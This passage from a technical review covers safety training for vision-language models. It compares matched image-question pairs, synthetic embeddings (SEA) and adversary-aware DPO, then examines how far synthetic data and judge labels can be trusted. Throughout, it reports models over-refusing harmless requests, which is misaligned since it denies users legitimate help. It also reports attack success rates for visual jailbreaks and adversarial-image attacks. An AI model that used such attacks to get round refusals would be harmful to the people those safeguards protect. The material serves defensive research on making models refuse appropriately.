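That is about one photograph in 172. Some of the others might still support an unsafe question, because the instructions told the model that most pictures were innocent and that it should decline if unsure, and it made only one attempt per photograph. SIUO obtained 102 valid questions from 2,000 pictures, a yield of 5.1%, but it used different image collections and people who could rewrite the questions. Even so, the many rejections show why this data is expensive. More than four-fifths of the examples that reached the last check failed it, even though the model that wrote them intended the combinations to be harmful.

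The surviving examples cover a narrow range of subjects. Dangerous behaviour accounts for 75.5% of them, because everyday photographs contain plenty of traffic, water, heights and tools. Only 13 involve hate, four involve cybercrime, and none involve misinformation.

Each photograph contributed one refusal and one ordinary answer, for a total of 1,420 training examples. The refusals also offer a safer alternative. In one SIUO case, a very cold user shares a picture of a fire and asks for the warmest place to put their hands. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B warned about the flames and suggested a heater or a blanket.

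The researchers compared this training with their own reproduction of Pragma-VL, a more resource-intensive method that uses a reward model and reinforcement learning. They produced two versions of Pragma-VL, and the table shows the one with the higher safety score.

| Model | Training | Safe answers on SIUO | Over-refusal on VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Matched questions | 69.5% | 7.0% |
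| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL | 61.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Matched questions | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL | 68.9% | 25.0% |

These are large gains for 18 to 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The researchers trained only small components added to the language model, equal to less than 0.3% of its parameters, and left the image encoder unchanged. The embeddings must therefore already have contained much of the visual information needed for SIUO. The models had to learn to use it, or at least to respond more cautiously when it was present.

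The comparison with Pragma-VL doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because the two methods used different data and training procedures. A better control would use 1,420 unmatched examples of the same kind. Lee and colleagues had less computing power than Pragma-VL's creators, though their 61.1% is close to the 63.5% originally reported with a different judge. They also used Qwen3-VL-32B both to write the training answers and to judge the SIUO answers, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

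A model could also take a shortcut with this data by refusing requests for advice and answering requests to describe the picture. Each photograph appears with both a refusal and an answer, but each risky question appears only with a refusal. VLGuard's harmless questions do not directly test for this shortcut. A more direct test would pair the risky questions with safe photographs, for example by showing a radiator and asking where to warm cold hands.

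### Do more pictures help, or does written reasoning?

MIS, the two-image dataset by Ding and colleagues, has no matched safe version of each request and relies instead on answers that include reasoning. These answers explain in words which feature matters, whereas a matched pair would show it by changing that feature.

The researchers tested the two parts separately with InternVL2.5-8B. One version kept the pictures but changed the answers to begin with "I'm sorry". Another removed the pictures and restored the original questions, which named the objects. The table also includes their version of VLGuard with reasoned answers, which uses one picture per question. The last two columns show accuracy on the paired scenes by Zhou and colleagues.

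| Training | Safe answers on SIUO | Safe scenes | Unsafe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.85% | 99.67% | 3.00% |
| MIS without pictures | 37.72% | 99.00% | 14.67% |
| MIS with "I'm sorry" answers | 68.26% | 43.67% | 72.67% |
| MIS with pictures and reasoning | 71.26% | 87.67% | 40.00% |
| VLGuard with reasoning | 64.23% | 88.33% | 35.44% |

Most of the gain on SIUO comes from training with images. A model trained on images with apologetic answers instead of reasoned ones scored almost as well as one trained with the full method. As with VLGuard, the reasoned answers reduced over-refusal but made the model miss more of the unsafe scenes. Without them, the model refused so readily that it handled fewer than half of the safe scenes correctly.

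Averaging the scores for safe and unsafe scenes gives 58.2% with "I'm sorry" answers and 63.8% with reasoning, so the model became somewhat better at telling the scenes apart. But it still failed on 60% of the unsafe ones. Some of its errors on safe scenes were debatable. For example, the benchmark counted it as a mistake when the model gave useful tennis tips for a picture of a child and added advice about protective equipment.

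Prompting the model for this kind of reasoning helped much less than training on MIS. On the easier MIS test, Qwen2-VL-7B's attack success rate (ASR) was 90.03% with no special instruction. Telling the model to assess safety before answering reduced it to 70.57%, while a general request to think step by step raised it to 95.88%. Training on MIS reduced it to 1.67%, although the training and test examples came from the same pipeline.

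The trained models also over-refused. On MOSSBench's harmless but risky-looking requests, InternVL2.5-8B's refusal rate rose from 5.67% to 20.33%, compared with 87.33% after training on the original VLGuard.

The evidence that two pictures work better than one is less clear. When both datasets had reasoned answers, InternVL2.5-8B scored seven points higher on SIUO after training on the two-picture MIS than on the single-picture VLGuard. MIS also has about twice as many unsafe examples, so the extra pictures may not explain the difference. The advantage was 9.5 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and only about one point for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. MiniCPM-V 2.6 did better with VLGuard, with 49.7% of its answers safe, compared with 38.32% after training on MIS.

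## Can training examples be made without pictures?

The language model inside a VLM receives only vectors, so a developer could make suitable vectors directly, without a picture. Lu and colleagues do this in SEA, reasoning that a training image of a bomb doesn't have to look like a bomb to a person as long as the model identifies it as one. They use synthetic embeddings, each of which is a vector or set of vectors optimised so that the model identifies it as an image of a given thing.

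Making training examples without pictures would avoid most of the searching, editing and checking that matched pairs require. It could also help with newer kinds of input, such as brain recordings, for which good generators may not exist.

### From a sentence to an embedding

SEA starts with text: harmful requests and safe answers. Suppose one request asks how to launder money through a restaurant.

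1. GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrase, "launder money", and replaces it with "this activity". (If the phrase named an object, the replacement would be "this product".) It also expands the phrase into a sentence, "a man is laundering money".
2. The researchers write two questions about an imaginary image, each with a target answer. One asks what activity the image shows, and its target is the sentence about laundering money. The other asks about the image's style, and its target comes at random from a short list that includes "comic" and "photograph". The style question makes the embeddings more varied.
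3. The encoder turns a blank image into an embedding, which serves as the starting point.
4. An optimiser adjusts the embedding, and nothing else, until the frozen model gives both target answers.
5. The researchers combine the finished embedding with the reworded question and the original safe answer, and fine-tune the VLM on the result. The embedding goes straight to the projector, so this training bypasses the encoder.

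The fourth step minimises this loss:

L(E) = −½ [log p(y₁ | x₁, P(E)) + log p(y₂ | x₂, P(E))]

Here E is the embedding and P is the projector. The content question and its target answer are x₁ and y₁, and the style question and its target are x₂ and y₂. The probability p comes from the frozen model, so lowering L makes the model more likely to describe the intended content and style. Unlike ordinary training, this step changes an input and leaves the model's weights fixed.

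The optimiser succeeded for 98.2% of the embeddings for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 93.7% of those for Qwen2-VL-7B. Lu and colleagues then reworded the question to check whether the embeddings worked only with the original wording. LLaVA's answers still named the intended content 87.8% of the time, compared with 69.5% for Qwen2-VL. Many of Qwen2-VL's embeddings therefore depended partly on the exact wording of the question.

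Each embedding for LLaVA took 23.86 seconds on average on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. For the 3,000 samples in the experiment, that comes to:

3,000 × 23.86 s = 71,580 s ≈ 19.9 hours

The embeddings don't depend on one another, so ten cards could finish in about two hours. The fine-tuning that follows needs more powerful hardware, but so does fine-tuning on real pictures.

### Results on images, video and audio

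The 3,000 text samples, 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless, came from SafeRLHF. Many of its preferred answers still contained harmful content, so Lu and colleagues had Llama 2 write new ones. They compared SEA with training on text alone and with training on VLGuard, the set of real image-text pairs.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate (ASR) on MM-SafetyBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The last column is the score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning.

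| Training | Written request | Generated picture | Typed words | Picture and words | Average ASR | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.50% | 30.20% | 27.32% | 62.78% | 41.7% | 1486 |
| VLGuard | 3.49% | 4.73% | 3.16% | 11.16% | 5.63% | 1304 |
| Text SFT | 7.78% | 5.57% | 2.31% | 37.69% | 13.33% | 1157 |
| SEA SFT | 4.09% | 0.74% | 0.16% | 2.74% | 1.93% | 1114 |
| Text DPO | 6.84% | 22.60% | 17.21% | 52.84% | 24.87% | 1433 |
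| SEA DPO | 7.27% | 6.56% | 2.77% | 23.20% | 9.95% | 1463 |

SEA with SFT had the lowest attack success rate on all three kinds of image. Most of its lead over text SFT came from images that combine a picture with typed words, since text SFT had already brought the rate below 8% on the other two kinds. Scoring may account for some of that lead. In one published example, the text-trained model only repeats the words in the picture, and the answer counts as unsafe.

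The averages cover only eight of the benchmark's 13 scenarios. Lu and colleagues left out five, including health and financial advice, because they thought expecting refusals there was too strict. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the figures hard to compare with those from other papers.

SFT also damaged the model's general ability. SEA SFT cut the MME score by 25%, and accuracy on a test of whether an object is in an image fell by 4.5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the version. Text SFT cut the MME score by 22%, so the synthetic embeddings were probably not the main cause. Neither data set included ordinary questions about pictures, and adding some might have limited the damage. SEA DPO cut the MME score by less than 2%, and Lu and colleagues recommend it for that reason, although ASR on the hardest images was still 23.2%.

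#### VA-SafetyBench

To test video and audio inputs, the researchers built VA-SafetyBench by converting MM-SafetyBench questions from the same eight scenarios. In the video half, the harmful content appears as a generated clip, as words on screen or as both. In the audio half, a synthetic voice speaks either the whole request or only the harmful phrase, sometimes with added noise. Both halves also include a version with the request in writing.

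Untrained models did much worse when the harm was outside the text. Averaged over all versions of the requests, Qwen2-VL-7B's attack success rate was 6.05% for written requests and 71.13% for videos that combined a clip with words.

| Training | Video ASR, Qwen2-VL-7B | Audio ASR, Qwen2-Audio-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.52% | 20.18% |
| Text SFT | 8.65% | 11.93% |
| SEA SFT | 0.34% | 2.26% |
| Text DPO | 8.28% | 16.40% |
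| SEA DPO | 3.56% | 4.90% |

*SEA* also gives 52.71% for the untrained video model. That average seems to include two figures from a separate comparison of ways to join video clips, and the lower one matches the results by scenario.

Text training achieved most of the reduction for video but less than half for audio, so synthetic embeddings added more for audio, where text transferred poorly. The embeddings had little effect on general video ability, which fell by at most 2.4 points on any test. SFT lowered all four general audio scores, while DPO lowered none.

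### Does the model learn from the embedding or the question?

SEA's training questions closely resemble those in MM-SafetyBench. Lu and colleagues based their method of extracting harmful phrases on that benchmark's, and began each training question by saying that the image shows an activity or a product. A typical test question says that the image shows a phrase describing an activity and asks for steps to perform "this activity". Chen and colleagues found that models trained on VLGuard relied on a single opening word, so a model could easily learn to refuse questions about "this activity" whatever the image shows. VA-SafetyBench uses the same questions with "the image" changed to "the video" or "the audio", so results on it can't rule this out.

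The comparison with text training is also inconclusive, because SEA both adds an embedding and rewrites the question. A useful control would keep the rewritten questions but pair each with the embedding of a blank image. If ASR fell just as far, the rewording would explain the drop. This is plausible for LLaVA-1.5, because replacing VLGuard's pictures with unrelated ones barely changed that model's ASR.

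SEA's lead over VLGuard is weak evidence that synthetic embeddings are better than pictures, because the two data sets also differ in their topics, questions and answers. Lu and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the data sets are the same size.

Lu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but some of their published examples suggest it could be a problem. The SEA-trained models refused to explain how to view adult content through a VPN and how to improve military technology, and both refusals counted as successes. Many developers would want a model to answer at least some versions of those questions. The harmless training samples might have taught the models some restraint in refusing, but the paper doesn't explain what those samples' embeddings depicted or whether the samples used the same question format.

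SEA would be well suited to making matched examples, because changing a target sentence is much easier than editing a photograph. A developer could pair the same question about "this activity" with one embedding for laundering money and another for baking bread, and train the model to refuse only the first.

#### One model at a time

Unlike a photograph, which works with any VLM, a synthetic embedding works only with the encoder and projector it was made for. A developer who changes either has to remake the embeddings. Lu and colleagues point out that most developers freeze the encoder during instruction tuning, which would let them mix synthetic and real examples. This approach suits LLaVA, but Qwen3-VL's developers trained the whole model at several stages, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate encoder. SEA might still work with these models, but Lu and colleagues tested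 it only on older designs.

#### Things the model already recognises

The optimisation stops when the model describes the embedding correctly, so every successful example shows something the model can already recognise. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a model may misread a real photograph and learn nothing useful from it. But the model will be used on real photographs, including ones it misreads. Training that bypasses the encoder can't train the encoder to detect details such as the labels on two bottles beside a sink.

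An embedding also contains little beyond one activity or object and a style. Real pictures have backgrounds, other people and small details, any of which may change the right answer. SEA's embeddings depict things that are harmful in themselves, so they don't train a model on cases such as a cliff paired with a question about running, where each is harmless on its own. A developer could in principle optimise an embedding for "a person is standing at the edge of a cliff", but the model would still have to infer why the edge matters.

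The best sign that the training carries over to real images comes from generated pictures without typed words, where the attack success rate was 0.74% with SEA SFT and 5.57% with text SFT. However, *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* cites evaluations in which safety fine-tuning improved benchmark results, but its effect still depended on the type of input and could weaken on unfamiliar combinations.

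Independent tests have been harder to run because, as of August 2026, Lu and colleagues had released VA-SafetyBench but not SEA's code or training data.

### Training on inputs that are hard to refuse

Adversarial training also optimises inputs, but for a different purpose. SEA looks for an embedding that depicts a given thing. Adversarial training looks for a small change to an input that makes the model most likely to fail, then trains the model to respond correctly anyway. Researchers write it as a contest between two optimisations:

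min over θ, max over δ: L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here x is the input, y is the desired answer, such as a refusal, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to give that answer. The inner step chooses the change δ that raises the loss most, within a limit that keeps the picture's meaning the same. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss. SEA makes its embeddings once, before training, but adversarial training must repeat the search because the hardest inputs change as the model learns.

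Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) applied this to refusal in *Adversary-Aware DPO*. They first used adversarial training to make a more robust reference model, the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison. They then ran DPO with images altered to favour a harmful answer, so that the model learned to prefer a refusal anyway. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), by another group, made a similar proposal in the same month, and both papers claim to be the first of their kind.

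The training set had only 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples. In the table, "optimised images" are adversarial-noise attacks tailored to each request, and "other images" come from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. MM-Vet measures general ability.

| Model | Training | ASR, optimised images | ASR, other images | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 84.0% | 55.1% | 29.9 |
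| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SFT | 76.0% | 10.3% | 28.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 33.0% | 8.8% | 28.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adversary-aware DPO | 0.5% | 0.0% | 24.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | The same, with reasoned refusals | 0.5% | 2.0% | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 31.5% | 54.9% | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | 7.5% | 23.5% | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adversary-aware DPO | 1.0% | 2.1% | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same, with reasoned refusals | 1.0% | 3.4% | 61.6 |

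Ordinary supervised fine-tuning barely protected LLaVA against optimised images, though it worked fairly well against the other images. Adversary-aware DPO reduced the attack success rate to almost zero on both. Of the five models tested, it worked least well on InternVL2-8B, whose attack success rate on optimised images fell from 65.5% to 9.0%.

The standard version used one stock apology for every refusal and noticeably reduced the model's general ability, which Weng and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. Reasoned refusals written by GPT-4o recovered most of the loss and raised the attack success rate only slightly. When choosing the training settings, they checked for wrongly refused questions on MM-Vet, but they did not test the model on harmless requests that look dangerous.

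Training is also slower than with DPO. One iteration on LLaVA-1.5 took 227 seconds instead of 45, and the ratio was similar for Qwen2-VL. The reference model also has to be trained separately. The whole project, including all the comparisons, used at least 2,400 GPU hours.

The tests resemble the training in some ways. The requests for the optimised attacks came from HarmBench, which also supplied the training pairs, and the training searches for difficult images in much the same way as those attacks do. The search produces a new version of each picture at every step, but the request and the scene stay the same. Adversarial training therefore can't add a kind of danger missing from the 200 unsafe pairs, though it can make those pairs much more useful against deliberate attacks.

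Weng and colleagues also tried altering the model's internal vectors instead of the pixels. On LLaVA-1.6, this gave an ASR of 10.5% on optimised images, compared with at most 0.5% when they altered the pixels. They suggest that internal changes cover less of the variety found in real attacks. SEA's embeddings enter the model at a different point and serve a different purpose, but this result is another reason to test them against more real pictures.

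#### Which part of the model needs the training?

Researchers disagree about where adversarial training helps most. *E²AT* (2025) reports larger gains from training the projector than from fine-tuning the image encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, conclude that the encoder needs adversarial training first. When they applied adversarial training to a LLaVA model with a standard encoder, the model did worse on both normal and altered images. When the encoder had already gone through large-scale adversarial training on images and text, the same procedure improved accuracy on visual questions under attack by 4.3%.

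The two findings may be compatible. *E²AT* compared its method with an encoder fine-tuned to stay close to the original, and Malik and colleagues argue that this constraint limits such encoders. Weng and colleagues succeeded with standard encoders, but they trained for refusal, and a model may be able to refuse a harmful request without interpreting the picture accurately. Malik and colleagues wanted correct captions and answers, yet their models also produced much less toxic text under visual jailbreaks, without any training on jailbreaks.

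A fixed set of training examples can also become outdated as new attacks appear. In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrain a VLM on its newly discovered failures, mixed with harmless examples. They report better results across benchmarks without the model refusing too many harmless requests. The new examples reword the questions but reuse existing pictures, so this approach does not supply missing scenes either.

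## How far can synthetic examples be trusted?

Generated pairs, edited pictures and synthetic embeddings all depend on models to write, draw or label training examples. A VLM trained on these examples also learns the models' mistakes, and a test set made the same way may not reveal them. An example can have the wrong label, contain nothing harmful when it was meant to be unsafe, or look unlike the pictures users send. A data set can also leave out certain dangers.

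### Labels that judges and people dispute

Wang and colleagues found that the three guard models that labelled SafeAtlas-VL's requests and answers disagreed substantially. On requests from BeaverTails-V, an outside dataset, two of the three, GuardReasoner-VL-7B and Llama Guard 4, have F1 scores of 87.5% and 42.5%, respectively. The choice of guard model could therefore change a large share of the labels.

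Judges also disagree about generated images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found that one guard model flagged 1.2% of 7.94 million generated images. When they discarded every image that any of four judges flagged, they lost 14.7% of their pool. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), three image checkers agreed with human labels on between 59.0% and 89.2% of 400 generated images.

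Reviewers in the human audit of SafeAtlas-VL judged 94.3% of 4,500 items correct, but this result provides little evidence about these disputes. They checked whether each image, request and answer fitted its harm category and whether the parts belonged together. They did not check the five safety levels. In a separate study, three people compared pairs of items and chose the riskier one or called a tie.

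| Difference in safety level | People agreed with the order | Tie | People chose the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

When five other people assigned risk levels directly to 600 items, their most common choice matched the data set's label 52.5% of the time and was within one level of it 83.8% of the time. The labels therefore reflect large differences in risk fairly well but small ones poorly.

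The 8-billion-parameter guard trained on these labels agreed with people 59.8% of the time, more often than the labels themselves did. Some labelling mistakes are probably random, and training on 1.5 million examples can average them out.

Shared mistakes are more serious. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 10% of examples. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of examples (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong on 10%, and their agreement will make the wrong answers look reliable. In the validation data, 6.6% of the answers that all three judges called safe were labeled unsafe. This suggests some shared error, although the validation labels may contain mistakes too.

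An error the judges share can spread to every model that depends on them. Wang and colleagues trained their guards to predict each judge's verdict as well as the combined level, and the 8B guard reproduces those verdicts 81% to 90% of the time. A developer might use such a guard to filter refusal data and later to score the finished VLM. If the judges miss the danger in a question about reaching further from a ladder, the guard learns to let it through, the VLM learns to answer it, and the final test counts the answer as safe.

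Testing the guard with familiar judges can overstate its performance. Its F1 score was 95.4% for requests and 93.2% for answers on SafeAtlas-VL's held-out test, but averaged 80.6% and 77.7% on outside tests. Different definitions of harm explain part of that gap. The best remedy is to have people label a random sample that includes examples on which the judges agree, because reviewing only disputed cases can't reveal mistakes the judges share.

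### Harmless pictures from harmful prompts

An image generator may also fail to depict the harm that its prompt describes. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with ViSUv2, which matches each of 195,000 real image-caption pairs with a generated pair. A language model rewrote each real caption around a harmful concept, and an image generator made a picture from the new caption.

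The researchers treated every generated caption and picture in their earlier data set, ViSU, as unsafe. But a caption about fraud may produce an ordinary office scene, and a harmless caption about an operating room may produce a disturbing picture. So for ViSUv2, they used classifiers to label each caption and picture separately.

| | Safe picture | Unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe caption** | 8.8% | 8.4% |
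| **Unsafe caption** | 30.5% | 52.3% |

Only 52.3% of the generated pairs were unsafe in both parts, although all had been assumed to be. Another 30.5% had only a safe picture, 8.4% had only a safe caption, and 8.8% were safe in both parts. The new labels therefore changed 17.2% of the captions and 39.3% of the pictures (about 77,000) from unsafe to safe.

In a check of 1,000 pairs, the new labels matched the majority view of three people for 86% of captions and 81% of pictures. The sample had equal numbers of pairs from each of the table's four cells, so accuracy across the whole data set may differ.

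Searching for existing images with unsafe keywords also returns many that are not unsafe. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) collected 12,932 images this way, some from the web and some from a gallery of generated pictures. Human annotators judged only 31% of each group unsafe.

Poppi and colleagues trained CLIP encoders to test the effect of assuming that all synthetic examples are unsafe. Their method moves the embeddings of unsafe items towards those of safe counterparts and leaves those of safe items roughly unchanged. They then used the encoders in an image generator and gave it risky prompts. When the synthetic examples were labelled separately, 3.5% of the generator's pictures were harmful, compared with 6.7% when training treated every example as unsafe.

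That experiment did not involve refusals, but the same mistake could damage refusal training. If the pipeline wrongly labeled an office scene as unsafe, a VLM trained to refuse harmless questions about that scene would learn to over-refuse.

Developers need to label the image and text as a combination as well as separately, because a picture of a cliff edge and a question about running would each count as safe on their own. They should assign the combined label after the final picture exists.

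### From generated pictures to real photographs

A model trained on generated images may learn something that doesn't carry over to photographs, even if the images are labelled correctly. Qu, Shen and colleagues tested existing image classifiers on real and generated images. The table gives some of the classifiers' F1 scores.

| Classifier | Training images | Content | Real images | Generated images |
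|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | Sexual | 78.3% | 67.8% |
| NudeNet | Real | Sexual | 65.0% | 59.6% |
| Q16 | Real | Violent | 69.3% | 61.2% |
| Q16 | Real | Shocking | 63.0% | 83.6% |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | Sexual | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | Violent | 24.7% | 53.3% |

Classifiers trained on only real or only generated images often did worse on the other kind, though Q16's results on shocking images are an exception. The real and generated images also differed in content, so these scores can't isolate the effect of appearance.

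A smaller experiment in *UnsafeBench* comes closer to testing the effect of appearance alone. The researchers took real images that classifiers had correctly flagged and made them look like oil paintings or rearranged them into grids. After removing variations whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell as the painted style became stronger or the grid had more parts. A classifier can evidently miss the same harm when its appearance changes, although image generators have improved since 2024, so these particular differences may matter less now.

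Newer research on training with generated images mostly concerns general image recognition. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove that good results on generated images can't guarantee good results on real ones. Suppose the two kinds of image never overlap and a classifier is flexible enough to treat them differently. If perfect classification is possible, then for any small number ε there can be a classifier with:

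error on generated images ≤ ε

error on real images ≥ 1 − ε

This classifier labels nearly all generated images correctly and nearly all real ones incorrectly. More generated data won't reveal the fault, because a good classifier would give almost the same results on it.

Researchers showed that a classifier can do well on generated images and still fail on real ones, using 32,200 generated counterparts of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A classifier they deliberately built to fail had an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training produced no gap this extreme. Across a range of models, those with fewer errors on generated images also tended to have fewer errors on real ones.

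Their proof also shows that a guarantee is possible if a classifier's output can't change abruptly between similar images. Its extra error on real images then depends on how many of them lie far from every generated training example. For refusal training, unusual photographs of rare dangers are therefore a greater concern than typical photographs of common ones.

*ShieldCLIP* includes a more relevant test, because its encoder was trained on generated unsafe images and then evaluated on real ones. Poppi and colleagues put the encoder into a LLaVA model and had it caption 1,000 real unsafe images from each of three sources.

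| Image encoder | NudeNet images | Other sexual images from the web | SMID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 58.6% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Safe-CLIP, trained on ViSU | 14.6% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| ShieldCLIP, trained on ViSUv2 | 12.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

The figures measure how often the captions were harmful. Training on generated unsafe images clearly affected the model's response to real ones, but the more careful labels added little here. In one published example, the original model describes what looks like blood in a sink and suggests someone is injured. With ShieldCLIP, it describes only a red and white sink with a spoon. A model that misses the blood can't offer the user help, so fewer harmful captions don't necessarily mean better judgement.

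None of these experiments compared a VLM trained to refuse using photographs with one trained using generated versions of the same scenes. That comparison would directly measure the effect of appearance.

For now, mixing real and generated images is the most sensible precaution. Qu, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on both, and it averaged 83.6% on five outside data sets, slightly above GPT-4V's 83.0%. *Data Safety* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much real data a developer needs to add, based on measured differences between generated and real images.

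### Missing scenes and inherited categories

Image generators also depict some harms better than others. Commercial models may refuse to depict serious harms, so Poppi and colleagues used generators without the usual restrictions. One of these still depicted male nudity poorly, so they used another for those captions. If a pipeline filters out refusals and bad images, the dataset will be short of examples of the harms that generators handle badly, and this shortage won't be visible in the total number of examples.

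Generated examples can also repeat the same few ideas. *ShieldCLIP* measures variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct items in a collection. Researchers compare the embeddings of all n items, divide the resulting similarity matrix by n and calculate:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. V is 1 if every item is identical and n if all n items are completely different.

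ViSUv2's unsafe captions score 55.1, an improvement on ViSU's 44.7, but I2P, a set of about 4,700 prompts that people had posted online, scores 99.9. I2P isn't directly comparable, because a classifier rated only 12.1% of its prompts harmful and they may cover many unrelated subjects. ViSUv2's captions also repeat less of their wording. Still, the scores suggest that a set with many more captions doesn't necessarily contain more distinct ideas.

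The problem can grow if developers keep training models on the output of earlier models. Odunlami and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues in which this process erased the rare parts of the original data. Dangerous scenes that people seldom photograph could disappear this way. The survey *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generated data can remain useful when developers add it to human data and keep the originals.

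Researchers also reuse lists of harms from earlier data sets. Wang and colleagues based SafeAtlas-VL's categories on SPA-VL's, which drew on earlier benchmarks and company policies. Poppi and colleagues expanded their list from 20 categories to 28 by grouping 578 harmful concepts from another data set, CoPro, and adding the groups least like their existing categories. This filled some gaps, but only with concepts already in CoPro.

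The pipeline also chose each harmful concept from the 50 closest to the original caption. This makes the rewritten scenes more believable, but it keeps them close to the everyday subjects of COCO and Flickr30k, the collections that supplied the photographs.

Accident reports and failures in real use could reveal some of the missing dangers, as everyday photographs did for Qu, Li and colleagues. Developers should also count the distinct scenes in each category. SafeAtlas-VL's generated pool averages about 24 pictures per prompt, and 24 pictures from one prompt are much less informative than pictures of 24 different scenes.

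### A test that would expose these errors

A sound evaluation has to differ from the training data in the places where synthetic examples are most likely to be wrong.

| Part of the test | How to build it | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | Use photographs that have not appeared in public data sets | The model handles only generated or familiar pictures |
| Unseen attacks | Leave whole types of attack out of training | The model has memorised a format |
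| No visual leakage | Keep only questions that people consider harmless without the picture | The model ignores the picture |
| Benign controls | Pair the risky question with a safe picture, and the risky picture with a safe question | The model refuses a scene or wording whatever the context |
| Independent judge | Use a judge that did not write, filter or label the training data, and have people check a sample | The model has learned a judge's mistakes |

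Real images are the hardest part of a test set to supply. A photographer can safely stage a ladder scene but not an assault, and the legal and privacy limits on training images also apply to test images. If researchers have to use generated images, they should report the results for those images separately.

Testing classifiers on unfamiliar data can reverse their ranking. Qu, Shen and colleagues trained image classifiers in three ways. A simple classifier on top of CLIP did best on images from the same collection as its training data, with an F1 score of 85.9%, but came last on the five outside data sets, averaging 75.2%. The fine-tuned LLaVA scored slightly lower on the familiar images, at 84.4%, but averaged 83.6% on the outside sets, which made it the better choice.

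Changing the classifier used to judge harm can also change the results. Poppi and colleagues labelled ViSUv2's pictures with NudeNet and Q16, then used the same pair to score an image generator. With prompts from SneakyPrompt, a set of attacks on image generators, the pair rated 40.0% of the untreated generator's pictures harmful. LlavaGuard, which was not used for the labelling, rated 70.7% harmful. Despite this difference, ShieldCLIP reduced the rate to about 1% by both measures.

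Human judgements need checking too. The three annotators of *UnsafeBench* had an agreement score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Written definitions and several annotators per item would help. Researchers should also publish the disputed cases so that others can apply a different safety policy.

Judge errors matter most when attack success rates are low. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of unsafe answers and 95% of safe ones, and a model's true ASR is 2%. The measured rate will be:

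(0.02 × 0.95) + (0.98 × 0.05) = 6.8%

Most of the apparent failures would be the judge's mistakes. A difference of one or two points between safety methods means little unless people have checked enough answers to estimate the judge's error rate.

Each category also needs enough test pairs to estimate its failure rate reliably. If a model responds safely to all 100 unsafe pairs in a category, its true failure rate on similar pairs could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Testing 100 unsafe pairs in each of SafeAtlas-VL's 55 subcategories would take 5,500 pairs, plus their benign controls.
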